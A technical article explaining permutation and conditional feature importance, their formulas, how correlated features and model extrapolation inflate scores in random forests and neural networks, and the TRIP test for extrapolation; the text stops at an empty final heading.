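# Permutation Feature Importance and Conditional Permutation Importance on Perturbed or Shifted Test Data

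## What the two scores measure and how they are computed

Permutation feature importance measures how much a fitted prediction model depends on one of its inputs. To compute it, an analyst records how well the model predicts on a test set, shuffles one input column across the rows, and records how much worse the predictions become. If the model ignores the column, the score is zero. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in his 2001 paper *Random Forests* for models that combine the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model because it requires only the model's predictions. A later variant, conditional feature importance, replaces the column's values with ones that are plausible given the rest of each row. For the same model and data, one score can be several times the other.

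### The procedure

The fitted model $f$ takes features $X_1,\dots,X_p$ and predicts an outcome $Y$. A loss function $L$ measures the error of each prediction, for instance as the squared difference between outcome and prediction. The test set has $n$ rows that were not used in training. $X_j$ is the feature under study, and $X_{-j}$ denotes all the others. Permutation importance (PFI) takes five steps.

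1. Compute the baseline loss, the average of $L(y_i, f(x_i))$ over the test rows.
2. Shuffle column $j$ across the rows and leave the outcome and the other columns alone. Row $i$ now holds a replacement value $\tilde x_{ij}$ that came from some other row.
3. Compute the average loss again, with the same $f$.
4. Subtract the baseline loss from the new loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles, $K$ times in all, and average the results.

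In one line:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}_j=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f(\tilde x^{(k)}_{ij},x_{i,-j})\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big).$$

*Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, uses the same method with performance measures where higher is better, so it subtracts the shuffled score from the original. Its example is a linear model of diabetes progression with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.356 on held-out data. Shuffling the most important feature lowers $R^2$ by an average of 0.204 over 30 shuffles, with a standard deviation of 0.050. The same feature's importance is about 1,014 when measured in mean squared error, so an importance score is hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

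Averaging over repeated shuffles reduces the randomness from shuffling, but not the uncertainty from a small test set. Instead of shuffling, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, pair every row's $X_j$ with every other row's remaining values and average the loss over all $n(n-1)$ pairs. They don't pair a row with itself, because that would bias the estimate. A random shuffle leaves one row in its old place on average, which multiplies the expected score by $(n-1)/n$, too small a change to matter with a thousand rows.

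The five steps above score the model as a whole. Breiman's version differs in that it scores each tree separately, on the training rows not used to fit that tree, and then averages the scores over trees (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013, *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*).

Conditional importance (CFI) changes only step 2. In place of a shuffled value, row $i$ receives a draw from the distribution of $X_j$ among cases that share its other feature values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, proposed this for forests. They cut the space of the other features into cells, using the split points of each tree, and shuffled $X_j$ only among rows in the same cell. Other conditional samplers, meaning procedures that produce such draws, have followed. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature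 Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, put both scores under one formula,

$$\mathrm{FI}_j=\mathbb E\big[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb E\big[L(Y,f(X))\big],$$

in which only the law of the replacement value differs:

- for PFI, $\tilde X_j$ follows the overall (marginal) distribution of $X_j$ and is independent of $Y$ and of $X_{-j}$;
- for CFI, $\tilde X_j$ follows the distribution of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$ and is independent of $Y$ once $X_{-j}$ is known.

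The sampler must fill in $X_j$ without using the outcome $Y$, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Otherwise, the new values could contain the same information about $Y$ that replacing $X_j$ is meant to remove.

The abbreviation CPI has two meanings in the literature. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, use it for the score called CFI here, which some papers call cPFI. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, use it for the "conditional predictive impact", a statistical test. The test also compares losses before and after replacement, but it takes the replacement values from knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that satisfy somewhat stricter conditions than ordinary conditional draws. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) gives the test's null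 hypothesis as an expected rise in loss of zero or less. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, an R package that implements both, use CFI for the score and CPI for the test, which is the sensible usage.

### A running example

Suppose the outcome is $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the features. Both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The loss is squared error, and the model is $f=x_1+x_2$, which has the lowest possible expected loss.

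The baseline loss is $\sigma^2$, since the model misses only the noise. After replacing $X_1$ the error becomes

$$Y-f(\tilde X_1,X_2)=\varepsilon+(X_1-\tilde X_1),$$

and its average square is $\sigma^2+\mathbb E[(X_1-\tilde X_1)^2]$. The score is therefore the average squared distance between the true value and its replacement.

Under shuffling, $X_1$ and $\tilde X_1$ are independent and each has variance 1, so the distance is $1+1$ and PFI is 2. Under conditional replacement, both are draws from the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$, which has variance $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so CFI is $2(0.19)=0.38$. By symmetry, $X_2$ has the same two scores.

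These are instances of general results. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected PFI per row is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. For CFI, the conditional variance replaces the variance. Gregorutti and colleagues extend the PFI result to any true regression function that is a sum of one-feature terms. The score is then twice the variance of the feature's own term, regardless of how the feature correlates with the others.

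The factor of two arises because half of each score comes from losing the information in $X_1$ and the other half from noise in the replacement value. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) therefore uses half of CFI. Under squared loss, and with the true regression function as the model, that half equals the total Sobol' index, which is the variance in the prediction that remains once all the other features are known. Here it is 0.19.

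Some authors report the ratio of the new loss to the baseline loss instead of the difference. Fisher and colleagues call this ratio "model reliance" when the values are shuffled. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. In the example, the PFI ratio is 3 with $\sigma^2=1$ and 21 with $\sigma^2=0.1$, although the difference is 2 in both cases and the model has not changed. Because the ratio changes with the baseline loss, the difference is safer for comparing test sets with unequal noise. All scores below are differences unless otherwise stated.

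### Why the two numbers differ

The PFI of 2 and the CFI of 0.38 are both correct, but they measure different things. PFI measures how much the loss would grow if the model received values of $X_1$ unrelated to the case at hand. $X_2$ already reveals most of $X_1$, and CFI counts only the part that $X_2$ cannot supply. If the correlation between the features changes while the model stays the same, PFI remains at 2, but CFI is 2 for uncorrelated features, 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.04 at 0.99.

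Debeer and Strobl illustrate the choice with a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. A clinic that can afford only one test wants to know how well each predicts the disease by itself. A clinic that will add one of them to an established test wants to know what each would add. CFI suits the second question. PFI comes closer to the first but does not quite answer it, because it is computed from a model that uses all the features together. In the running example, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $1.9x_1$, which reduces the variance of the outcome by 3.61. The PFI of $X_1$ is 2, which measures how heavily this model relies on $X_1$.

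Both procedures evaluate the same fitted model $f$ before and after the replacement, without retraining it, so the scores apply only to that model. For example, the model $1.9x_2$ ignores $X_1$, and its baseline loss is only 0.19 higher than that of $x_1+x_2$, yet its PFI is 0 for $X_1$ and 7.22 for $X_2$. Two analysts with nearly equal models could honestly report opposite rankings. A feature with a low score in a bad model may also matter a great deal in a good one, so the scikit-learn documentation advises checking the model's held-out performance first. Burk and colleagues distinguish the importance of a feature to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm that would produce a somewhat different model from each new sample, and to the true relation between features and outcome. PFI and CFI as defined here measure the first kind. Claims about the other two need further assumptions or further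 models.

### What a zero means

If a model does not use $X_j$, replacing its value cannot change any prediction, so both scores are exactly zero. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) proves this for every choice of conditioning features. Users mostly want to infer something about the model or the world from a score, which requires more assumptions. The table assumes scores without sampling error and a perfect conditional sampler.

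| Score | Conclusion | What the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| PFI or CFI is not zero | The model uses the feature | Nothing more |
| PFI is zero | The model does not use the feature | Squared loss, and a model equal to the true regression function |
| PFI is not zero | The feature by itself is associated with the outcome | The feature is independent of the others given the outcome |
| CFI is not zero | The feature tells something about the outcome beyond the others | Nothing more |
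| CFI is zero | The feature adds nothing about the outcome given the others | A model that is optimal for cross-entropy loss |

The second row follows from an identity that Hooker and Mentch use in their proofs. Write $\tilde X$ for the row with its replacement value. Under squared loss the score equals

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(X)-f(\tilde X))^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E\big[(Y-f(X))(f(X)-f(\tilde X))\big].$$

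The first term is zero only if the predictions do not change. The second is zero when $f$ is the true regression function, the mean of $Y$ given the features. With a worse model, the second term can be negative and offset the first. In the running example, the model $f=x_1+\tfrac{19}{9}x_2$ puts far too much weight on $X_2$. Its loss is $\sigma^2+1.23$ both before and after shuffling $X_1$, because the extra weight on $X_2$ makes up for the lost $X_1$. PFI for $X_1$ is therefore zero even though its coefficient is 1, while CFI is 0.38.

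The score can be negative. For example, if $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and the model is $f=-x_1$, with the wrong sign, shuffling $X_1$ lowers the loss from $\sigma^2+4$ to $\sigma^2+2$. Fisher and colleagues note that models with negative scores are typically suboptimal, since a model that did not rely on the feature would often do at least as well.

On the third row, Strobl and colleagues explain why PFI is hard to interpret as a measure of a feature's relationship to the outcome. Shuffling $X_j$ is guaranteed to leave the expected loss unchanged only if $X_j$ is independent of both the outcome and the other features, so a positive score may reflect dependence on either. Ewald and colleagues give a simple example. Let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, let $Y$ be unrelated to both with variance 1, and let the model be $x_1-x_2$. The prediction is always zero and the loss is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises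 the loss to 3, so PFI is 2 for a feature unrelated to the outcome, while CFI is correctly zero.

Even when features are independent of each other, a positive PFI does not imply that a feature on its own is associated with $Y$. If $Y$ is 1 exactly when two independent fair coins land differently, each coin alone is independent of $Y$, but a perfect model has a positive PFI for both.

The last row depends on the loss. Cross-entropy evaluates the whole predicted probability distribution, whereas squared loss evaluates only the predicted mean. If a feature affects the spread of $Y$ but not its mean, the best model under squared loss does not use that feature, so every score is zero even though the feature is informative.

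Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the claim by Ewald and colleagues that PFI cannot inform about association given the other features. They show that if the model is the true regression function, the noise is additive and no feature is an exact function of the others, then PFI is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing given the rest. Both results are correct, but this one concerns the true regression function rather than a fitted model. Its first condition excludes training errors, and its last excludes the copied feature in the example above. In the running example, where the model is the true function, PFI and CFI agree that $X_1$ matters and disagree only about how much. This agreement is not guaranteed for a fitted model, so the table is the better guide there.

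### Conditioning on chosen features

König and colleagues define relative feature importance by drawing the replacement value from the distribution of $X_j$ given a chosen set $G$ of variables, independently of everything else once $G$ is known. The score equals PFI when $G$ is empty and CFI when $G$ contains all the other features, and other choices of $G$ give a range of scores that account for only some of the dependence between features. If a third variable in the running example had a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$ and none with the noise, conditioning on it alone would give $2(1-0.36)=1.28$.

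The set may contain variables absent from the model's training data. In one of their simulations, a confounder $C$ influences the outcome and two of the three features but is missing from the training data. The fitted linear model gives all three features sizeable weights. When the scores are computed relative to $C$, the score of the first feature, which is unrelated to $C$, does not change. The second feature's score drops, and the third's vanishes because that feature is linked to the outcome only through $C$. In general, neither PFI nor CFI can distinguish these cases.

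*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) recommends such partial conditioning when the user knows which features are confounders. It also warns about colliders, variables that two others influence, because conditioning on one creates an association with no causal basis. König and colleagues caution that if $X_j$ depends on features outside $G$, the replacement breaks that dependence, which alone can make the score positive.

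Many scores published as conditional are relative ones. Strobl and colleagues conditioned only on features whose correlation with $X_j$ was at least 0.2, and Debeer and Strobl make the threshold adjustable, so the score can move between the marginal and conditional extremes. Comparing two conditional scores therefore requires knowing which features each one conditions on.

### Perturbing the test data on purpose, and finding them already perturbed

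Every score above involves a temporary perturbation that the analyst makes to the test data. The data may also have been damaged before the analyst opened the file. Here, "test-data corruption" means only this earlier damage, such as sensor noise, a column in the wrong unit, or values that a faulty join assigned to the wrong rows. Usage differs elsewhere, and scikit-learn's documentation, for example, uses "corrupted version of the data" for the shuffled table. The analyst's perturbation affects only the first of the two losses in the score. Corruption also affects the baseline loss, so it can raise or lower the difference between them.

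The test data may also be perfectly clean and come from a different population. The joint distribution of features and outcome factors into $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change between training and test:

- Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. In the running example, the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ might drop from 0.9 to 0.5 while $Y$ is still their sum plus noise.
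- Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. The effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ might halve, so that a model which still adds the two features at full weight is now wrong.

The replacement step is itself an artificial shift of this sort. CFI preserves the distribution of the features, $P(X)$, and changes only how the outcome relates to them. PFI also changes this relationship, but when features are dependent, it changes $P(X)$ too. With a correlation of 0.9, for example, shuffling pairs high values of $X_1$ with low values of $X_2$, which hardly ever occur together. The model must then extrapolate, predicting where it had almost no training data. The linear model in the running example extrapolates without error, which is why its PFI is exactly 2.

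## Why shuffling a dependent feature can inflate its score

Shuffling a column leaves each of its values plausible but can create implausible rows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a table with columns for gender and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Their paper became the 2021 journal article *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, with Siyu Zhou as third author.

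In the running example, every shuffled row is possible, but many would be very rare in real data. The gap $X_1-X_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in real rows and 1.41 in shuffled ones. It exceeds 1.34 in either direction in about 0.3% of real rows and 34% of shuffled rows. The model has to return a prediction for every shuffled row, but its training data hardly constrain its predictions for the rare ones.

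Those predictions can change the score a lot. On real rows, where the two features are nearly equal, the models $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ both predict almost the same thing as $x_1+x_2$, and each has an expected loss only 0.05 above the minimum. Yet the PFI of $X_1$ is 4.35 for the first model and 0.55 for the second, compared with 2 for the correct model, $x_1+x_2$.

More generally, let $e(x)=f(x)-(x_1+x_2)$ be the error of a fitted model $f$ at the point $x$, and let $\tilde X$ be a row whose $X_1$ has been replaced. Expanding the squares gives

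$$\mathrm{PFI}_1=2+\Big(\mathbb E[e(\tilde X)^2]-\mathbb E[e(X)^2]\Big)-2\,\mathbb E\big[(X_1-\tilde X_1)\,e(\tilde X)\big].$$

The 2 is the score of the true function. The bracketed term is the increase in the model's squared error when shuffling moves rows outside the region that the data cover. It is usually positive, because training keeps errors small only where there are data. The last term lowers the score if the model responds too weakly to $X_1$ in the empty region and raises it if the model responds too strongly. Extrapolation can therefore inflate or deflate a score, depending on the learning method.

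### Linear regression as the benchmark

The problem disappears for linear models fitted by least squares, because the formula for their expected PFI on the training rows has no term for correlation between features. By the theorem of Hooker and Mentch mentioned earlier, this expected PFI is $2\hat\beta_j^2s_j^2$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimated coefficient of feature $j$ and $s_j^2$ is the feature's variance in those rows.

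The proof starts from the identity behind the table of zero scores, which contains a squared change in predictions and a cross term. In a linear model, the prediction for row $i$ changes by $\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-\tilde x_{ij})$. On the training data, least-squares residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. The replacement value, averaged over all shuffles, equals the feature's mean, so the cross term averages to zero. The stated score is therefore the average of $\hat\beta_j^2(x_{ij}-\tilde x_{ij})^2$ over rows and shuffles. On new test rows, the residuals are only approximately uncorrelated with the features, so the result is also approximate.

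The theorem ties the score to the coefficient, but the coefficient may be wrong where there are no data. If the true relation curves there, a straight line misses the curve and the score does not reflect this error. High correlation also makes the coefficients noisier, which raises the average of their squares. With 100 training rows and $\sigma^2=1$, the expected PFI in the running example is about 2.11 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.02 at zero. This difference is small compared with the effect in flexible models.

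### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, feature 6 had 0, and features 7 to 10 had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A Gaussian copula, which links variables without changing their individual distributions, joined the first two features with a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. All the other features were independent.

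They fitted a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and a linear regression to 2,000 rows. They then shuffled each feature, ranked the ten from least to most important, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulated data sets. When the features were independent, all three models recovered the order of the coefficients, including the tie among features 1 to 5. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5, which have the same coefficient of 1, and often above feature 9, whose coefficient is 1.2. Exact scores grow with the square of the coefficient, so a feature with a coefficient of 1 overtakes feature 9 only if its score is inflated by at least 44% relative to feature 9's. The linear regression's ranks did not change.

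More data only partly corrected the distortion. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch varied the correlation between the two linked features from 0 to 0.9 and the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. Both features had a coefficient of 0.8, the same as feature 8, so the three should tie for ranks 3 to 5, an average of 4. In small samples, any correlation was enough to lift the pair above features with a coefficient of 1. As the sample grew, the distortion vanished for weak correlations but only shrank for strong ones, where the pair's average rank never fell below 5.

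The study's design limits its conclusions in two ways. Ranks show only that the inflation was large enough to change the order of the features, not how large it was. The main scores also come from the training rows, where a flexible model may have fitted noise. This second limitation matters less, because the forest's out-of-bag scores, which test each tree only on rows it was not trained on, showed the same pattern, and showed it more strongly in small samples.

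Inflated scores can cause harm in backward elimination, where an analyst repeatedly drops the lowest-scoring feature. Hooker and colleagues point out that this procedure can keep two correlated features and drop a third that predicts better than either.

### What forests and networks do off the data

A smaller experiment by Hooker and Mentch shows where the inflation comes from. They generated 200 points with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, so that $X_2$ has no effect, and again linked the two features at 0.9. They then fitted a random forest, and repeated this 100 times. The forest learned the right function in the region covered by the data, where its predictions changed only with $x_1$, but outside that region its predictions changed with both features. Shuffling $X_2$ moves many rows outside the region, so $X_2$ gains importance even though it is irrelevant.

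This happens because a tree cuts the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the query's rectangle, even if those rows are far from the query. For example, the query $x_1=0.1$, $x_2=0.9$ has no training rows nearby, so its rectangle has to extend to rows farther away. In one tree it extends down along $x_2$ to the rows where both features are near 0.1, and the prediction is about 0.1, which is correct. In another it extends along $x_1$ to the rows where both are near 0.9, and the prediction is about 0.9. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its prediction is somewhere in between. The original row had $x_2$ near 0.1 and a prediction near 0.1, so shuffling $x_2$ has changed the prediction a lot even though $x_2$ is irrelevant.

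Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that this does not fully explain the ten-feature result. The two linked features have equal effects there, so a forest that mixes trees following one with trees following the other can still make predictions that are about right. Their second explanation is that the trees split more often on the linked features, which have a strong joint signal because they rise and fall together. More splits make the rectangles smaller, which reduces the flattening that averaging causes at the edges of a feature's range. The forest thus underestimates the effects of features 1 and 2 less than those of features 3 to 5. Part of the change in rank therefore comes from training and would exist without any extrapolation.

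Scoring trees one at a time, as Breiman's version does, can add to the inflation. If half the trees in the running example predict $2x_1$ and the other half predict $2x_2$, the forest's average is $x_1+x_2$, which is correct everywhere, and its PFI for $X_1$ is 2. When the trees are scored separately, those that use $x_1$ score 7.6 and the others score 0, so the average is 3.8. This would be unlikely with independent features, because a tree that ignored one of them would predict badly. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, prove that the main software implementations of the forest score converge to different quantities as the data grow. They also show that when features are dependent, the score does not target the right quantity for detecting influential features, so a larger sample does not generally fix the problem.

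Neural networks go wrong in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the problem in which only $X_1$ matters and compared their predictions. The networks agreed where there was data but diverged widely away from it, much as high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of the points they were fitted to. Squared loss counts this variation as error, so even if the networks were right on average in the empty region, a single network's PFI would on average be too high by the extra variance. Repeating the shuffle doesn't reveal this variance, because every repeat uses the same network. Retraining with different random starting weights would reveal at least some of it.

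### Two causes in a random forest

More than a decade before the journal article, Strobl and colleagues had separated the effect of training from the effect of shuffling. Their simulation has twelve normally distributed features with variance 1. The first four have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the other eight are independent. The table gives the coefficients, each feature's correlation with the outcome, and the scores that the true regression function would receive under squared loss.

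| Feature | Coefficient | Correlated with others | Correlation with outcome | Exact PFI | Exact CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 5 | yes | 0.82 | 50 | 6.6 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | yes | 0.80 | 8 | 1.1 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | yes | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | −5 | no | −0.36 | 50 | 50 |
| $X_7$ | −2 | no | −0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| $X_8$ to $X_{12}$ | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first cause is split selection. A tree chooses its first split by evaluating each feature on its own. $X_4$ has no effect of its own, but it is correlated with three features that do, so at this stage it appears far more useful than $X_5$, which has a large effect. Strobl and colleagues varied mtry, the number of randomly drawn features among which each split must choose. With mtry at 1, each split had only one candidate, so trees used $X_3$ and $X_4$ for their first split as often as $X_1$ and $X_2$. With more candidates,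 trees used $X_3$ and $X_4$ less often than $X_1$ and $X_2$ but still more often than $X_5$ and $X_6$. Later splits removed most, but not all, of this advantage, because a tree that has already split on $X_1$ gains little from $X_4$.

The second cause is the shuffling scheme, which breaks the feature's link to the other features as well as its link to the outcome. Over 500 simulated data sets, the shuffled scores of the correlated features were far too high relative to the coefficients, especially when mtry was small. Shuffling only within cells of similar rows, the forest version of CFI, brought the scores much closer to the coefficients. But $X_3$ and $X_4$ still scored higher than their independent counterparts $X_7$ and $X_8$. Strobl and colleagues attribute the remaining inflation to split selection. No choice of replacement value can fix that, because the forest already relies on the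 proxy before anyone computes a score.

The two causes interact. The table shows that shuffling alone does not inflate the score when the model is exact, since the PFI of $X_4$ is zero however strongly it correlates with the other features. But if a forest has learned to use $X_4$ as a stand-in for $X_1$, its predictions change when shuffling separates the two, which produces the high score.

### With and without real effects

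Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) reran this design in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* to settle a disagreement. Earlier work by Nicodemus and Malley had found that forests favour *uncorrelated* features, which seemed to contradict Strobl. They used 2,000 rows, 500 replications and 5,000 trees per forest. They compared the coefficients above with a version in which every coefficient was zero, making the outcome pure noise.

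Both findings held up. When features had real effects, forests that considered three or eight candidate features per split (mtry) chose the correlated features more often at the first split. Over all splits, they used the strong independent features $X_5$ and $X_6$ slightly more often, because correlated features compete for places in the same tree. Permutation importance scores were higher for the correlated features, and the gap narrowed as mtry rose from 3 to 8.

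The inflation nearly vanished when no feature had a real effect. The correlated features scored about 0.014 higher than the others in ordinary random forests, and less than 0.0005 higher in a variant that chooses splits by significance tests. So correlation substantially inflates a feature's importance in a trained forest only when there is some real signal in the data. In theory, a model can still give a high PFI to a feature unrelated to the outcome, as $x_1-x_2$ does in the copied-feature example, but these forests did not learn such a model.

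Some software divides a feature's importance by its standard error across trees. Nicodemus and colleagues found that this scaled score favored correlated features even when no feature was related to the outcome, and that it grew with the number of trees, so there is little reason to use it.

In all these simulations, the effects within the correlated group have the same sign, which the papers do not discuss. If two features had coefficients of 5 and −5 and a correlation of 0.9, the slope of the outcome on the first feature alone would be only $5-0.9\times5=0.5$. Trees would then tend not to use either feature for the first split, and split selection would disfavor correlated features. The claim that forests favor correlated features is safest where those features push the outcome in the same direction.

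### A bias or a legitimate reading?

Researchers disagree about whether the higher scores are an error, and Strobl has co-written papers that take a milder view than the 2008 paper. Nicodemus and colleagues argue that it depends on the application. In a genome-wide association study, which searches the genome for variants linked to a disease, markers that lie close together are usually correlated. High scores for the neighbors of a causal variant help to locate the region, so the shuffled score may be better as a first screen. In a small study that aims to separate true influences from their correlates, they would prefer the conditional score.

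Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, call high scores for such proxies "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance, but they object that users expect something else. Suppose hospitals with well-trained staff assess the health of a fetus correctly more often, and also tend to have clean floors. Clean floors are then associated with correct assessments, and a forest may give them a high score. In a regression, the coefficient of clean floors would vanish once staff training is in the model, so a user accustomed to regression is likely to misread the forest's score.

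Hooker and colleagues respond to the defense by distinguishing two effects that are both called "bias". The first occurs when the function is known and fixed, and PFI treats each feature as something one could change on its own. Whether that is sensible depends on the application, and they do not count it as an error. The second occurs when an analyst fits a forest and uses its score to estimate a feature's importance under the true function. The estimate is too high for correlated features, and the excess grows with the correlation. This is a bias in the ordinary statistical sense, and the marginal reading cannot justify it, because it is measured against the true function's marginal score. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for extrapolation, attributes the high shuffled scores in its own simulations to the same cause.

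The argument does not apply to an audit of one particular model, a case that Hooker and colleagues set aside. A high score for $X_4$ is correct if the audit asks how this forest behaves when the dependence between its inputs is broken. But this does little to justify PFI as a measure of association. In the table, $X_4$ has an exact PFI of zero despite a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome. An analyst who wants to know which features are associated with the outcome can compute that directly, without relying on a model's extrapolations.

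Strobl and colleagues judged scores by how well they matched the coefficients, which is the right standard for PFI but not for CFI. They counted it a success that $X_1$ and $X_5$, with coefficients of 5 and −5, scored almost the same under conditional shuffling. Exact conditional scores would be 6.6 for $X_1$ and 50 for $X_5$, because the other three correlated features already supply most of what $X_1$ contains. The near-equal scores suggest that the cells held the other features only loosely fixed. Nicodemus and colleagues, with larger trees, did find lower conditional scores for $X_1$ than for $X_5$ when mtry was 3 or 8. They described this as inflation of $X_5$, but the definition of CFI implies such a difference.

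Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that correlation makes shuffled scores too *low*. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) argues that correlated features mask each other, since accuracy hardly drops when the others still carry the shuffled feature's information. It proposes to remove all the correlated features before computing a feature's score. Gregorutti and colleagues provide a formula that fits this complaint. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $c$, each with the same correlation $\tau$ with a normally distributed outcome of variance 1, the exact score is

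$$\mathrm{PFI}=2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau=0.7$, the PFI given by the formula falls from 0.98 for uncorrelated features to 0.27 at a correlation of 0.9. In the running example, PFI stays at 2 whatever the correlation because the coefficients are fixed. In the formula, each feature's association with the outcome is fixed instead, so the coefficients must shrink as the correlation rises, here from 0.7 to 0.37. In either case, the inflation in a fitted forest or network is a departure from the exact score.

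The same formula shows that even an exact score can be surprisingly large. If the correlation is −0.9 and $\tau=0.2$, both coefficients are 2, and PFI is 8 even though the outcome's variance is 1. The model is the true function, so there is no extrapolation error. PFI is large because the two features' contributions nearly cancel in real rows, and shuffling one feature stops them from cancelling. This follows from how PFI is defined, so a better model would not help.

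Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, agree that extrapolation is a problem but reject the usual conclusion that CFI is the remedy. They consider it just as serious to underestimate an important feature because it has a close correlate, especially if someone might later control the two features separately. They propose a score built from the effects of many small changes to a feature, each made close to real data. Their ranking agreed closely with PFI's when the fitted model extrapolated well, and was closer than PFI's to the known truth when the model extrapolated poorly. This supports Hooker and colleagues' explanation of the inflation but does not settle whether they are right to prefer conditional scores. A dependent feature's PFI is therefore not necessarily wrong, but a user needs to find out whether the model extrapolates badly on the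 rows that shuffling creates.

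## Checking whether a score rests on extrapolation

The quickest check uses only the features. The analyst trains a model to predict $X_j$ from the other features and computes its $R^2$ on held-out rows. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, recommend doing this before computing PFI, because an $R^2$ near 1 means that shuffling will create many rows unlike any in the training data. In the running example, the $R^2$ is 0.81. Pairwise correlations are a poor substitute. In one of their simulations, five other features together explain 93% of the variance of $X_1$, although none of the five has an absolute correlation with $X_1$ above 0.5.

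A score can rest on extrapolation even when $R^2$ is low. Suppose the data lie on a circle, with $X_1=\sin\theta$ and $X_2=\cos\theta$ for a random angle $\theta$. For any value of $X_2$, positive and negative values of $X_1$ are equally likely, so the best prediction of $X_1$ is always zero and $R^2$ is 0. Yet shuffling $X_1$ moves most rows off the circle. A high $R^2$ may also be harmless, because some models, such as the linear model in the running example, extrapolate well.

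### The TRIP test

*TRIP*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Foote and Danny Krizanc, proposes a test that uses the fitted model as well as the features. The name stands for "Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation", and the test is built for random forests. It looks at each tree's leaf, the rectangle that the query falls into. If the training rows there are far from the query, the tree is extrapolating. Let $\mathcal L_i(x)$ be the training rows in the leaf of tree $i$ that contains $x$, let $d$ be a distance such as the Euclidean one, and let $t$ be the number of trees. The average leaf distance of $x$ is

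$$A(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{z\in\mathcal L_i(x)}d(x,z)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}|\mathcal L_i(x)|}.$$

In both kinds of tree from the earlier forest example, the query $x_1=0.1$, $x_2=0.9$ is about 0.8 away from the rows in its leaf, whereas an ordinary row has much closer neighbors.

Even an ordinary row is some distance from its neighbors, so the measure needs a reference point. Before training the forest, the analyst adds a baseline feature drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because this feature is independent of everything else, shuffling it cannot create an implausible row. The test has four steps.

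1. Shuffle feature $j$ and record the average leaf distance $A_i^{(j)}$ of every test row $i$.
2. Shuffle the baseline feature instead and record $A_i^{(B)}$ for the same rows.
3. Compute the average difference, $s=\frac1n\sum_i\big(A_i^{(j)}-A_i^{(B)}\big)$.
4. Swap the two labels at random within each pair, recompute the average, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than $s$.

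A small p-value means that shuffling feature $j$ takes rows farther from the training data than chance would explain.

The random swaps are justified if $X_j$ is independent of the other features, because a row with $X_j$ shuffled is then as ordinary as the same row with the baseline shuffled, and the two distances are interchangeable. Foote and Krizanc justify the swaps by the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero, but equal averages alone are not enough. With enough test rows, even a slight dependence can produce a tiny p-value, and with few rows the test can miss serious extrapolation, so $s$ is worth reporting next to the p-value.

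### Simulations and the wine data

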